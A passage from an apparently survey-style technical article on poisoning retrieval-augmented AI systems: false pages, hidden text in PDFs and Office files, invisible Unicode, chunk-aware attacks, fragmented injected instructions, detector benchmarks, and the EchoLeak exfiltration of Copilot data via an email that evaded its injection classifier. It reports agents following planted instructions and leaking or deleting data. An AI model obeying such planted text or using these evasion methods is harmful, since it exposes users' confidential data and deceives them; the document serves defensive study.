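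On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, PoisonedRAG's texts filled all five places but hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy of about 84%. The new documents lowered it to between 37% and 52%, perhaps because they explicitly reject the correct answer, which GPT-4o probably already knew for many of the questions.

Studying the wording of the shown pages helped only a little. Attack success with Llama 3.1 8B was at most about four points lower without that step. Knowing where to publish may matter more, but the offline tests couldn't measure that because the researchers put the documents directly into the corpus.

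Choi and colleagues then published false pages on outside sites and questioned two live products, which had answered every question correctly beforehand.

| Subject | ChatGPT cited a poisoned page | ChatGPT accuracy afterwards | Perplexity cited a poisoned page | Perplexity accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
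| Everyday questions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Product reviews | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

The percentages are rough because each target had only five or ten questions, and both products have changed since. ChatGPT was most vulnerable on obscure subjects, where a false page has few competitors. Hiding the sources would not solve the problem, because an attacker could still guess that a system uses Wikipedia. It would also stop users from checking answers against the sources.

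### Do models defer to apparent authority?

The attacks above change several things at once. Controlled tests change only the apparent source, and their results are mixed.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They attached different sources to the tables and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The agencies and newspapers were all invented, so an official-sounding name was enough to influence the models' answers.

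Repetition could outweigh this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. AuthChain may also benefit from repetition, since both halves of its document support the same false answer.

Web addresses also influence what models choose. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose products, hotels and research papers from search results. They identified the sites each model tended to choose or avoid, then swapped the sites' labels between items that met the same requirements. For every model in all three domains, the same item did better under a favoured site's label, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the difference was 27 points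 for products and 14 for papers.

The models were choosing between offers, not between conflicting facts. A site's reputation mattered less when the listing contained the relevant information. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the favoured site's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points in the five models tested.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that such preferences usually carry over from a brand's name to its web address and social media handle if the spelling is similar. They warn that attackers could exploit this by impersonating brands. Models also cite documents more often when they are labelled as human-written, even if the label is false, according to *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024).

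However, citations can backfire. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real and made-up citations added. On false claims, a made-up citation lowered the error rate by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by about 14 for Llama 3.1 8B, as if it had prompted closer scrutiny. It raised the error rates of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 4.6 points. On true claims, made-up citations increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

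Claimed expertise had a more consistent effect in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026). Wrong hints on medical questions swayed three small models more when the hints were attributed to someone with more expertise.

Models also differ in how much they use evidence about a source's reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting reports with each source's track record, then swapped the track records. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B all identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time. Yet the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none. Ignoring track records makes a model harder to fool with a forged one, but also prevents it from using genuine ones to choose between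 sources.

An attacker therefore can't count on a famous name to work with every model. Borrowed authority probably matters most when the model has little other information, as with Schuster and colleagues' fictional facts or a company's private warranty terms.

### Source labels that the document's author cannot write

The standard defence is to keep the source label outside the document's text. When the system collects a file, it records the domain, the uploading account or a valid signature in a field that the document's author can't edit. The search can then use this field to rank or exclude documents before the model reads them. The false manual would be labelled as a wiki page from a particular account, whatever its title.

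Labeling a document with its site's domain defeats a forged title, but it fails when a trusted site hosts contributions from the public. The Drosamir profile did come from LinkedIn, so the label would be accurate and would still give a stranger's text the site's reputation. Recording the account as well would help only if the system could tell which accounts deserve trust. That is feasible for a company's staff but much harder for the open web.

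Labels meant for the user have to remain after the model rewrites the text. In the Copilot example, the author's name exposed Eve's report until a sentence in the report caused Copilot to leave the name out of its answer. Having software add the list of sources after the model has finished would prevent this.

Giving the labels to the model offers weaker protection, because some models barely use information about reliability and a document can contain a line that imitates a label. Asking a model to judge reliability itself may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small test in which gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

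The system also has to assign the label itself, because an attacker can fill in the "author" or "publisher" field of an uploaded file as easily as the title. Even a valid signature proves only who signed the page, so a manufacturer's outdated warranty page would pass a signature check.

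## Text that the software reads and people do not see

Anyone who opens the false wiki page can read that the X200 has a one-year warranty, and a colleague in the service department would probably spot the mistake. People can miss such a mistake if the text in the index differs from the page on the screen. For example, a distributor could send the company a brochure that shows the correct warranty but also contains a hidden sentence giving the wrong one. The brochure would be a valid file and look normal in a PDF reader.

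### How the page and the text come apart

The text that a loader extracts for the index can differ from what a person sees on the screen. A PDF page consists of commands that choose a font, size and colour, move to a position and draw characters. A PDF reader carries out all of these commands, but many loaders collect the characters and ignore their appearance. These loaders therefore extract text that a person can't see, such as white type on a white page, type of almost zero size and type beyond the edge of the page.

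Web pages can also hide text, using style rules that make a sentence transparent or move it far off the screen. If the loader keeps the words but discards the style rules, nothing in the index distinguishes the hidden sentence from the visible ones.

A file can legitimately contain text that does not appear on the page. Alternative text describes a picture for people who use screen readers, metadata records details such as the author and date, and HTML comments are notes for programmers. Loaders differ in which of these they extract. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites research in which HTML comments were missing from the displayed page but present in the raw text that a system gave to its model.

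The characters themselves can also mislead. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width, such as one that keeps two neighbouring letters from joining. If an attacker puts one inside "X200", a person sees no change, but a keyword search for "X200" may no longer find it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes three other tricks: replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, using a control character to reverse the order in which text appears, and using a backspace character to remove a neighbouring character from view.

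A PDF can mislead a loader even without hidden text. Its fonts contain the shapes to draw, and a separate table lists the letters that a program should use for searching and copying. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and letters to match, so a page can show one word and yield another when a loader extracts it. The trick worked on all six text-extraction tools they tested. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used manipulated fonts in the same way on web pages.

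### Attacks on document loaders

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) studied how such tricks affect RAG systems. They distinguish two ways to tamper with a document: content obfuscation, which garbles legitimate text for the software but leaves it readable to people, and content injection, which adds text that only the software reads.

Injection and obfuscation suit different attackers. Injection requires only the ability to add a document, while obfuscation requires control of the document that contains the true information. Outsiders usually lack that control, but a supplier has it over its own paperwork. A supplier that must disclose a recall could obfuscate the notice so that customers can read it but an assistant cannot find it.

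*PhantomText Toolkit*, the code that accompanies the paper, can obfuscate text with zero-width characters, look-alike letters, added accents and reversed text direction. It can also inject text in tiny or transparent type. Its documentation lists three more injection methods as still in development: text that matches the background, text outside the page and metadata.

Castagnaro and colleagues also classify nine attacks by their effect on the system. According to *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, these attacks threaten the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their effects include leaked data, false or biased answers and crashes. Injection and obfuscation can each produce several of these effects. For example, an attacker can cause a false answer by injecting a wrong warranty period or by obfuscating the right one.

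The main experiment applied 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files and passed them through five popular loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. Look-alike letters and manipulated fonts worked every time, according to OwnYourAI, while text in the metadata mostly failed. The 74.4% covers only the loading step, and the text must still meet the retrieval and generation conditions. Castagnaro and colleagues therefore also tested six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and report high success rates.

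Whether obfuscation hides a text from a vector search depends on the embedding model. In *BullyRAG*, a conference talk, Huang, Yang and Chen (2024) added zero-width spaces to a text and measured the change in its cosine similarity, presumably to a query. The similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.21 with one model and from 0.61 to 0.53 with another. It didn't change with a third, GTE-small, whose tokenizer ignores the added characters.

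Injection can also hide a copied question or a garbled trigger from human readers, but not from a perplexity filter that runs on the extracted text, which includes the hidden words.

### Tests on current products

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text that software reads from a PDF differ from what people see on the page. When they tested these methods on seven commercial AI services in March 2026, each service repeated the false content at least once for between 12 and 21 of the methods. The services never produced the false content in 1,260 runs with control files that had not been manipulated. The results depended more on the software that processed the upload than on the model, and the same model could receive different text through a vendor's website than through the vendor's programming interface.

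Office files allow similar attacks. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used extraction tools and found 19 places in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where at least one tool read text that people don't see. In 12 other places, at least one tool dropped text that people do see. Li then built five kinds of misleading file and gave them to eight products in October 2026:

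- A compliance report contained a false security certification in hidden text.
- A manual gave the maximum safe pressure in a page footer, which many tools skip.
- A budget stored 1,000,000 in a cell whose number format displayed it as $1,000.
- A slide read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but its text boxes were stored in reverse order.
- A report read "authorized" after a hidden "un".

The table shows how often, in ten trials, each product adopted the misleading reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

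| Product | Hidden claim | Skipped footer | Number format | Reversed slide | Hidden "un" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

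The number format was the most effective trick even though it hides no text. ChatGPT resisted every trick that used hidden text, but not the altered number or the reversed slide. The last four products are coding agents, which choose their own tools for opening a file. Two of them did much better than the rest, perhaps because they inspected the files more thoroughly.

Ten successes out of ten mean that a product consistently misread the same scenario, but other files of the same kind might give different results. Li and Liu and Ming also gave each file directly to the product, so the files didn't have to outrank others to appear in the search results.

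### Hidden instructions in social-web pages

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, included the search step in their tests. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, has 6,200 pages that imitate social-media posts, about half with hidden or off-screen text. The attacker's pages contain instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model follows them. Guo and Wei used the system prompt to tell the models, which included Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text.

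Guo and Wei tested three defences. Sanitising removes hidden elements from a page, and normalising replaces or deletes unusual Unicode characters. A citation rule makes the model support every sentence of its answer with a retrieved passage.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden HTML element | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
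| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

ARIA labels tell screen readers what a button or menu does. Sanitising had little effect on instructions in these labels, probably because the sanitiser keeps the labels for accessibility.

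Sanitising and normalising stop different attacks. If their effects simply combined, they would lower the average to about 10%, so the citation rule seems to account for much of the remaining drop to 4.7%.

In tests on 2,350 real blogs, forum pages and product documents, the undefended system followed 22.7% of the instructions. When Guo and Wei adapted the attacks, it followed 28.9%, but adding all three defences reduced this to 5.4%.

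### RAG-Pull: invisible characters in code searches

Invisible characters can also raise a text's rank. In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) attacked a system that retrieves code examples for a code-writing model. They inserted invisible characters, chosen from a set of 382, to bring the embedding of a malicious example closer to that of a programmer's question. Their algorithm tries many combinations of characters and positions, keeps those that raise the similarity and recombines them. It needs access to the embedding model's output but not its parameters.

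The attacker can alter the malicious code, the question or both. The attacker can alter the question if, for instance, the programmer copies it from a website that offers to improve prompts. The table shows how often the malicious code reached the top five results. The last row gives the range for four different malicious examples.

| Questions | Only the code altered | Only the question altered | Both altered |
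|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Python, general tasks | 17% | 23% | 100% |
| Python, security examples | 2–17% | 2–44% | 100% |

An attacker who can only add documents has to alter the code, which worked poorly. The malicious example was ranked against only a few hundred others, and a real code collection would be much larger. Some of the successes also used code that ranked highly before it was altered. Stambolic and colleagues think a longer search would work better.

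An attacker who alters both the question and the code needs no search. The attacker inserts the same invisible character throughout both, and the two texts become similar because each contains so many copies of it.

The model did not always use the malicious code when it was retrieved. With both texts altered, the code appeared in the output for 84% of the Java questions when the model received only the top result, but for 9% when it received the top five. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, legitimate texts in the context weakened the attack.

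### Hidden text in ordinary files

Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits Report* documents a real case in an industry report by RWA.io, which had transparent text on its cover and on page 9. The cover text contained instructions for AI systems on how to present RWA.io in a summary. Turrin does not blame the company and writes that its staff "were as surprised as I was". Li notes that job applicants use the same trick when they hide text in a CV for the software that screens it.

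However, most hidden text is harmless. Li checked 2,229 ordinary Office files from public collections and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of the spreadsheets. Of the presentations, 71% had speaker notes, which an audience doesn't see but many loaders read. An operator who rejected every file with hidden text would lose a large share of the corpus.

### What the countermeasures cost

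Stripping invisible elements takes little computing time. In Guo and Wei's tests, sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a response that typically took about a second. Sanitising and normalising together lowered ranking quality (nDCG@10) on clean pages from 0.598 to 0.589, and the system answered about 2% fewer questions.

The larger problem with removing hidden text is that some of it is useful. If a diagram of the X200 shows where the pressure valve is, the alternative text may be the only written description of its location. Removing that text from the index leaves the original file intact for someone with a screen reader, but the assistant can no longer use it to answer questions. Scanned documents are harder to handle because a searchable scan is usually a picture of the page with a layer of invisible text behind it. A filter that strips all invisible text would leave nothing to search.

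Filters also recognise only some methods of hiding. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool with a built-in filter for hidden PDF text, passed on misleading text for 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 methods. One of these was the manipulated font table, which leaves no hidden text for a filter to remove.

Normalising Unicode takes even less time, about five milliseconds, but it can damage legitimate text. The standard form that Guo and Wei used, NFKC, turns 10² into 102, which matters in a technical manual. Persian and several Indian languages need zero-width characters for correct spelling. NFKC also leaves Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones unchanged. Catching them requires a separate table of look-alikes, which could garble genuine Russian text.

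The most thorough check is to turn each page into an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the extracted text. Sabr Research recommends this method. PhantomLint, a detector described in *CrackedPDFs*, also compares the displayed document with the text that a model would read. Such comparisons can expose white text, manipulated fonts and altered numbers without a separate rule for each.

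Li estimates that rendering a document and having a model read the images takes about 100 times as much computing as extracting the text. Liu and Ming found a commercial chat product that seemed to read short PDFs as images but switched to extracted text for longer ones, which made it vulnerable again.

OCR makes mistakes, so a comparison has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker may need only a small difference, such as the two letters that the hidden "un" adds to a report. An operator could skip the comparison and index only the OCR text, but would then lose the structure of tables and spreadsheets and all the alternative text.

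Li proposes a faster method for Office files, called Prism. It uses the file's formatting rules to work out which text is visible and how each number appears, then passes only the visible text and the numbers as displayed to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Prism renders the document only when the rules don't determine what a person would see, as with the order of text boxes on a slide.

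None of these methods would stop the false wiki page about the X200. Its text is ordinary black type in standard characters, and an image of the page would match the extracted text exactly. Even in Guo and Wei's benchmark, which they built around hidden text, 49% of the attacks that got past the defences were instructions in plain view. The citation rule was the most effective defence against those, reducing their success by 78%. But it works by restricting the model to claims in the retrieved passages, and the wiki page contains the claim that the warranty lasts one year, so the model could repeat that claim and cite the page correctly.

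## Instructions split across chunks

A splitter cuts every document, including an attacker's, by length, line breaks and punctuation. Although chunking wasn't designed as a defence, it sometimes works as one, because the model may never receive a complete command if an injected instruction is split across two chunks.

### Cuts that disable an attack

An injection usually contains a command and some extra wording meant to make the model obey it. Early attackers wrote this wording by hand and often began it with line breaks or a row of symbols to make the document seem to end there. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) pointed out in *Neural Exec* that most splitters look for line breaks when choosing where to cut, so they tend to split these injections across chunks.

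To measure this, they put injections at random places in a paragraph that answered a test question, mixed the paragraph with unrelated ones, and ran the result through a common splitter and a vector search. An attempt succeeded only if the search returned the complete injection. With chunks of 500 characters, injections that an algorithm had optimised to fit on a single line succeeded about 80% of the time. Handwritten ones succeeded less often, mainly because of their line breaks. Smaller chunks lowered the success rate, because the splitter cuts the text more often and each chunk has less room for the on-topic text that gets it retrieved.

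A splitter that only counts tokens can cut a 60-token instruction at any of the 59 gaps between its tokens. If the instruction sits at a random place in a long document, the chance of a cut is 59/128, or 46%, with 128-token chunks and 59/512, or 12%, with 512-token chunks.

Overlap between neighbouring chunks reduces this risk by keeping sentences near a boundary in context. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends chunks of 512 tokens with a 25% overlap (128 tokens), and Google's RAG Engine defaults to 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any text of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, so the splitter can't disable the 60-token instruction. Overlap can also help the attacker, because when a sentence appears in two chunks, both may reach the top-k. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes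 that chunk settings can repeat poisoned content as well as dilute it.

### Poison written to survive chunking

Chunking can also make false claims less effective. Nie and colleagues compared three published attacks with their own chunk-aware attack, first in a system that only runs a search and then in one that also splits documents and reranks the results. The table shows the range of success rates across six models and three datasets.

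| Attack | Search only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Chunk-aware attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

In the chunk-aware attack, GPT-4o drafts a document in which every passage is on the subject and contains the false answer. An algorithm then replaces words to raise the scores that a retriever and a reranker give each chunk. It repeats this for several chunk sizes and shifts the boundaries at random, because the attacker doesn't know where the target system will split the document.

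On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded 92% of the time. Success fell to 61% without the shifted boundaries, 56% without the reranker's score, and 43% without the part that keeps each chunk coherent. A version optimised only for the search reached 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. The attacker needs models similar to the target's retriever and reranker, or at least access to a reranker's scores.

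The collapse of the older attacks is probably exaggerated. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, and even 512 characters is only about 80 words, a fraction of the sizes that Microsoft and Google suggest. PoisonedRAG's original texts, a question followed by about 30 words, would fit whole into 512 characters. Yet Nie and colleagues found that its documents lost nearly 30% of their similarity to the question at that size, so they probably tested longer versions. A reranker is unlikely to explain the rest of the collapse, since adding one to Qian's tests of SilentRetrieval lowered that attack's score by only 12 points.

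Chunking at realistic sizes seems to be a weak obstacle to poisoning. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* reports that 512-token chunks overlapping by 128 tokens did not reduce the success of its attack, though the attack's main documents mostly fit into one chunk.

### One instruction in two fragments

An attacker can also split an instruction across passages on purpose. A filter that checks each passage separately for a complete command will then find none. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would reassemble such an instruction and carry it out.

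The attack uses two fragments and a cue. For example, one fragment might describe an action and the other its target. The cue directs the agent to find the fragments, combine them and follow the result. Neither fragment may contain the whole instruction, and the cue must not mention the action, target, tool or data. The attacker scatters the fragments through a long stretch of filler text and puts the cue at the end.

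Lee and colleagues tested seven models as agents that handled email, GitHub repositories or Slack messages. Each setting had three ordinary tasks, and for each task the attacker had nine possible objectives, such as leaking data, deleting something or damaging a reputation. That makes 81 combinations per model. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the unwanted action.

A search program adapted the wording to each target. It ran the agent, had one language model grade the attempt and explain what went wrong, and had another rewrite the fragments and the cue. The fragments had 8,000 tokens of filler, roughly 6,000 words. For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran the same search with the instruction whole and no filler, a set-up based on an earlier attack called Trojan Hippo.

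| Model | Whole instruction | Fragments in one text | Fragments in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

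Fragmentation helped most against models that usually ignored a whole instruction, such as Qwen. It made almost no difference with GPT-4.1, which was already easy to attack. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted nearly every attack, though the success rate rose to 14.8% with 16,000 tokens of filler. Fragmented instructions succeeded much more often than whole ones in email (69.8% versus 31.7%) and Slack (55.0% versus 15.9%), but the difference was small on GitHub (59.3% versus 50.8%).

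Other ways of searching for a whole instruction did better against some models. One of them, TAP, reached 84.0% on Ministral, well above the fragments. An attacker who tried all four whole-instruction searches in the paper and kept the best one for each model would average about 41%, which narrows the fragments' lead to 20 points.

The counting method inflates all of these figures. A search could run the agent up to 129 times for each objective and stopped at the first success, so 61.4% is the share of objectives for which the search found a text that worked once. Agents vary between runs, so the same text might fail the next time. Even a text that works in only 1% of runs has a 73% chance of working at least once in 129 tries. The whole-instruction search had the same number of tries, so the comparison between the two is fair, but neither figure predicts how often a single planted email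 would work.

During the attack, the agents completed the user's own task in only 49% of cases on average, so about half the time the user might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Which parts of the attack matter

To separate the effects of the fragments from those of the filler, Lee and colleagues ran four new sets of searches on the four models where their attack had gained most.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
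|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

The zero is surprising because two adjacent fragments nearly form a whole instruction, and a whole instruction worked 29% of the time. Perhaps the cue stands out more in a short message, where an order to combine two neighbouring sentences looks strange. But more filler did not always help. Average success across all seven models rose from 54.1% with 2,000 tokens to 61.4% with 8,000, and was 60.8% with 16,000.

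The adaptive search mattered at least as much. Fragments placed in long filler without first being refined against the target succeeded in only 5.1% of cases. Some of that difference must come from the number of attempts rather than better wording.

Lee and colleagues also took attacks that had worked and replaced one or both fragments with neutral text. With both replaced, the cue never worked. With one fragment left, the attack worked in 0% to 29% of runs, depending on the model and setting. Some fragments therefore contained enough for the agent to guess the rest, and a filter might recognise those on their own.

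In the last column of the table of models, the two fragments reached the agent through different tool outputs, such as two emails. Average success was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. But this version also repeated each fragment three times and added an opening text that encouraged the agent to remember and connect related information, so the drop from 61.4% to 40.7% doesn't isolate the effect of separating the fragments. Results varied widely by model. The success rate against Qwen fell from 72% when the fragments shared a text to 4% when they were separated, while Ministral became more vulnerable.

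### Getting every part into the same context

Unlike a simple injection, this attack requires the attacker to run the target configuration repeatedly and see which tools the agent uses. That is feasible for a product that anyone can subscribe to, or for an agent built from public components. An outsider would find it much harder with a company's internal assistant, whose system prompt and tools are private.

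All the parts must also reach the same context. Suppose an instruction is split across three chunks, and the search returns each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three arrive together 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A whole instruction in one chunk would arrive 60% of the time and take up one place in the top-k instead of three.

In practice, the parts would not be retrieved independently. If the attacker surrounds each part with text on the same subject, a query that retrieves one will probably retrieve the others. The cue needs this text most because it contains nothing about the subject. The attacker can also plant two copies of each part. If the copies are retrieved independently, the search finds at least one copy of a given part with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and finds all three parts 59% of the time. But this puts six suspicious texts in the corpus for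 someone to find. An attacker may do better with many complete pieces that the search can retrieve separately, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because they need no reassembly.

The limit is weaker for agents, because many of them search first and then open the whole file or email that looks relevant. If the three parts are in one file, and the agent opens the file whenever the search returns any of its chunks, the agent receives the complete instruction with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, compared with 21.6% for a system that passes on only the retrieved chunks.

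The main experiment in *Divide and Inject* put both fragments and the cue in one text, so it resembles the case of an opened file. It did not measure whether a ranked search would retrieve the fragments. A system that passes on five chunks of 512 tokens gives the model only 2,560 tokens of retrieved text. That may be enough, since the attack worked with 2,000 tokens of filler, but the attacker would have to rely on other people's chunks to separate the fragments.

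### Checking the assembled context

If no single chunk contains the command, an operator could instead check the complete context just before the model reads it. This takes more computation because the system has to check the context for every query instead of checking each document once. The detector also has to evaluate a much longer text.

Lee and colleagues tested no defences, so there is no direct evidence on how well such a check would catch their attack. The best indirect evidence comes from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which ran four detectors on complete contexts from 13 datasets. When a detector flagged a context, the system refused to answer. The adaptive attack in the table rewrites an instruction in ten styles and then revises it according to how the defence responds. The system used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to generate answers.

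| Detector | Task score without an attack | Success of a plain instruction | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

None of the detectors stopped adaptive attacks without blocking a large share of harmless contexts. Long contexts were especially difficult for DataSentinel. On one task of finding a passage in a long text, its false alarms cut the system's score from 100% to 8%. One of the ten styles splits the instruction into fragments, but the main results combine all ten, so they don't show whether fragments are harder to detect than the other styles.

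The answering model also sees the complete context, but it often fails to respond safely when a harmful request is split into fragments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests. In a context of 64,000 tokens, the models responded safely 95% of the time on average when a request appeared in one piece, but 45% of the time when it was split into two complementary fragments. Rates for the split requests ranged from 2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 82% for GPT-5.2.

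The models reassembled harmless requests accurately, so poor reading comprehension doesn't seem to be the cause. They often failed to judge whether the reassembled content was harmful. More reasoning before the answer made the models safer but required more computation and did not remove the problem. Unlike in an injection, the user asked the model to put the information together. When an order comes from a document instead, an agent has an additional reason to be suspicious.

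The cue may be the attack's weakest point because it is an instruction to the model that needs no reassembly, so even a filter that reads one chunk at a time could flag it. The ablations always kept the cue, so they don't show how often an agent would act on the fragments without it. Defences that have the model process each passage separately would also keep the fragments apart, though they make it harder to combine evidence from legitimate passages.

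Fragments may also arrive at different times. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier attack that splits an injection across several security log entries. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect prompt injections, includes attacks whose parts reach the agent in successive interactions. It concludes that a detector may have to link information across sources and remember what the agent read earlier. A check of the current context would miss a fragment that the agent read last week and summarised in its memory.

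## One email indexed under many topics: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The email repeated a complete set of instructions many times, each time under a different workplace topic, so that some part of it would match whatever the employee asked Copilot next.

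According to Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the research team Aim Labs built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the two disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public copy of the vulnerability record, both scores reflect an easy attack that exposed confidential data, but Microsoft also counted the flaw as crossing from one security zone into another and allowing some tampering.

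Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### How an outsider's email reached private files

Only employees can query Copilot, but outsiders can send email to the mailboxes it searches. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, OneDrive files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. If part of an outsider's email ranks high enough, it enters the same context as the confidential files the search returned. Access permissions don't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read both the email and the files.

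Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. When the model followed them, it put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's browser automatically requested the image through a Microsoft service, which passed the data on to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

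### RAG spraying

The attacker could not see or choose that question. Studying the company to guess what its staff might ask would help a little, but Ravia still expected a poor retrieval rate. An email on one topic has one position in the index, and only questions near that position retrieve it.

The solution was "RAG spraying", which gives the attacker many positions by sending either many short emails or one very long email that the system splits into many chunks. Aim Labs chose the long email.

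Aim Labs first planned to spread the chunks out by adding random characters to copies of the same text. A language model can still read an altered copy, but the copy's embedding may be far from the original's. With an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't predict where the altered copies' embeddings would be.

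They used plain headings instead. Each section of the email was presented as a complete guide to some staff matter, such as onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. Like the copied question in PoisonedRAG, the heading helps the text get retrieved, but it matches a subject rather than an exact question. Repeating the instructions also protects the attack from the splitter, because a cut that ruins one section leaves the others whole.

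Copilot retrieved the email when Aim Labs asked it about various topics. Ravia only assumed for simplicity that Copilot used a vector search, and he gives no retrieval rate, so we know that spraying worked but not how reliably.

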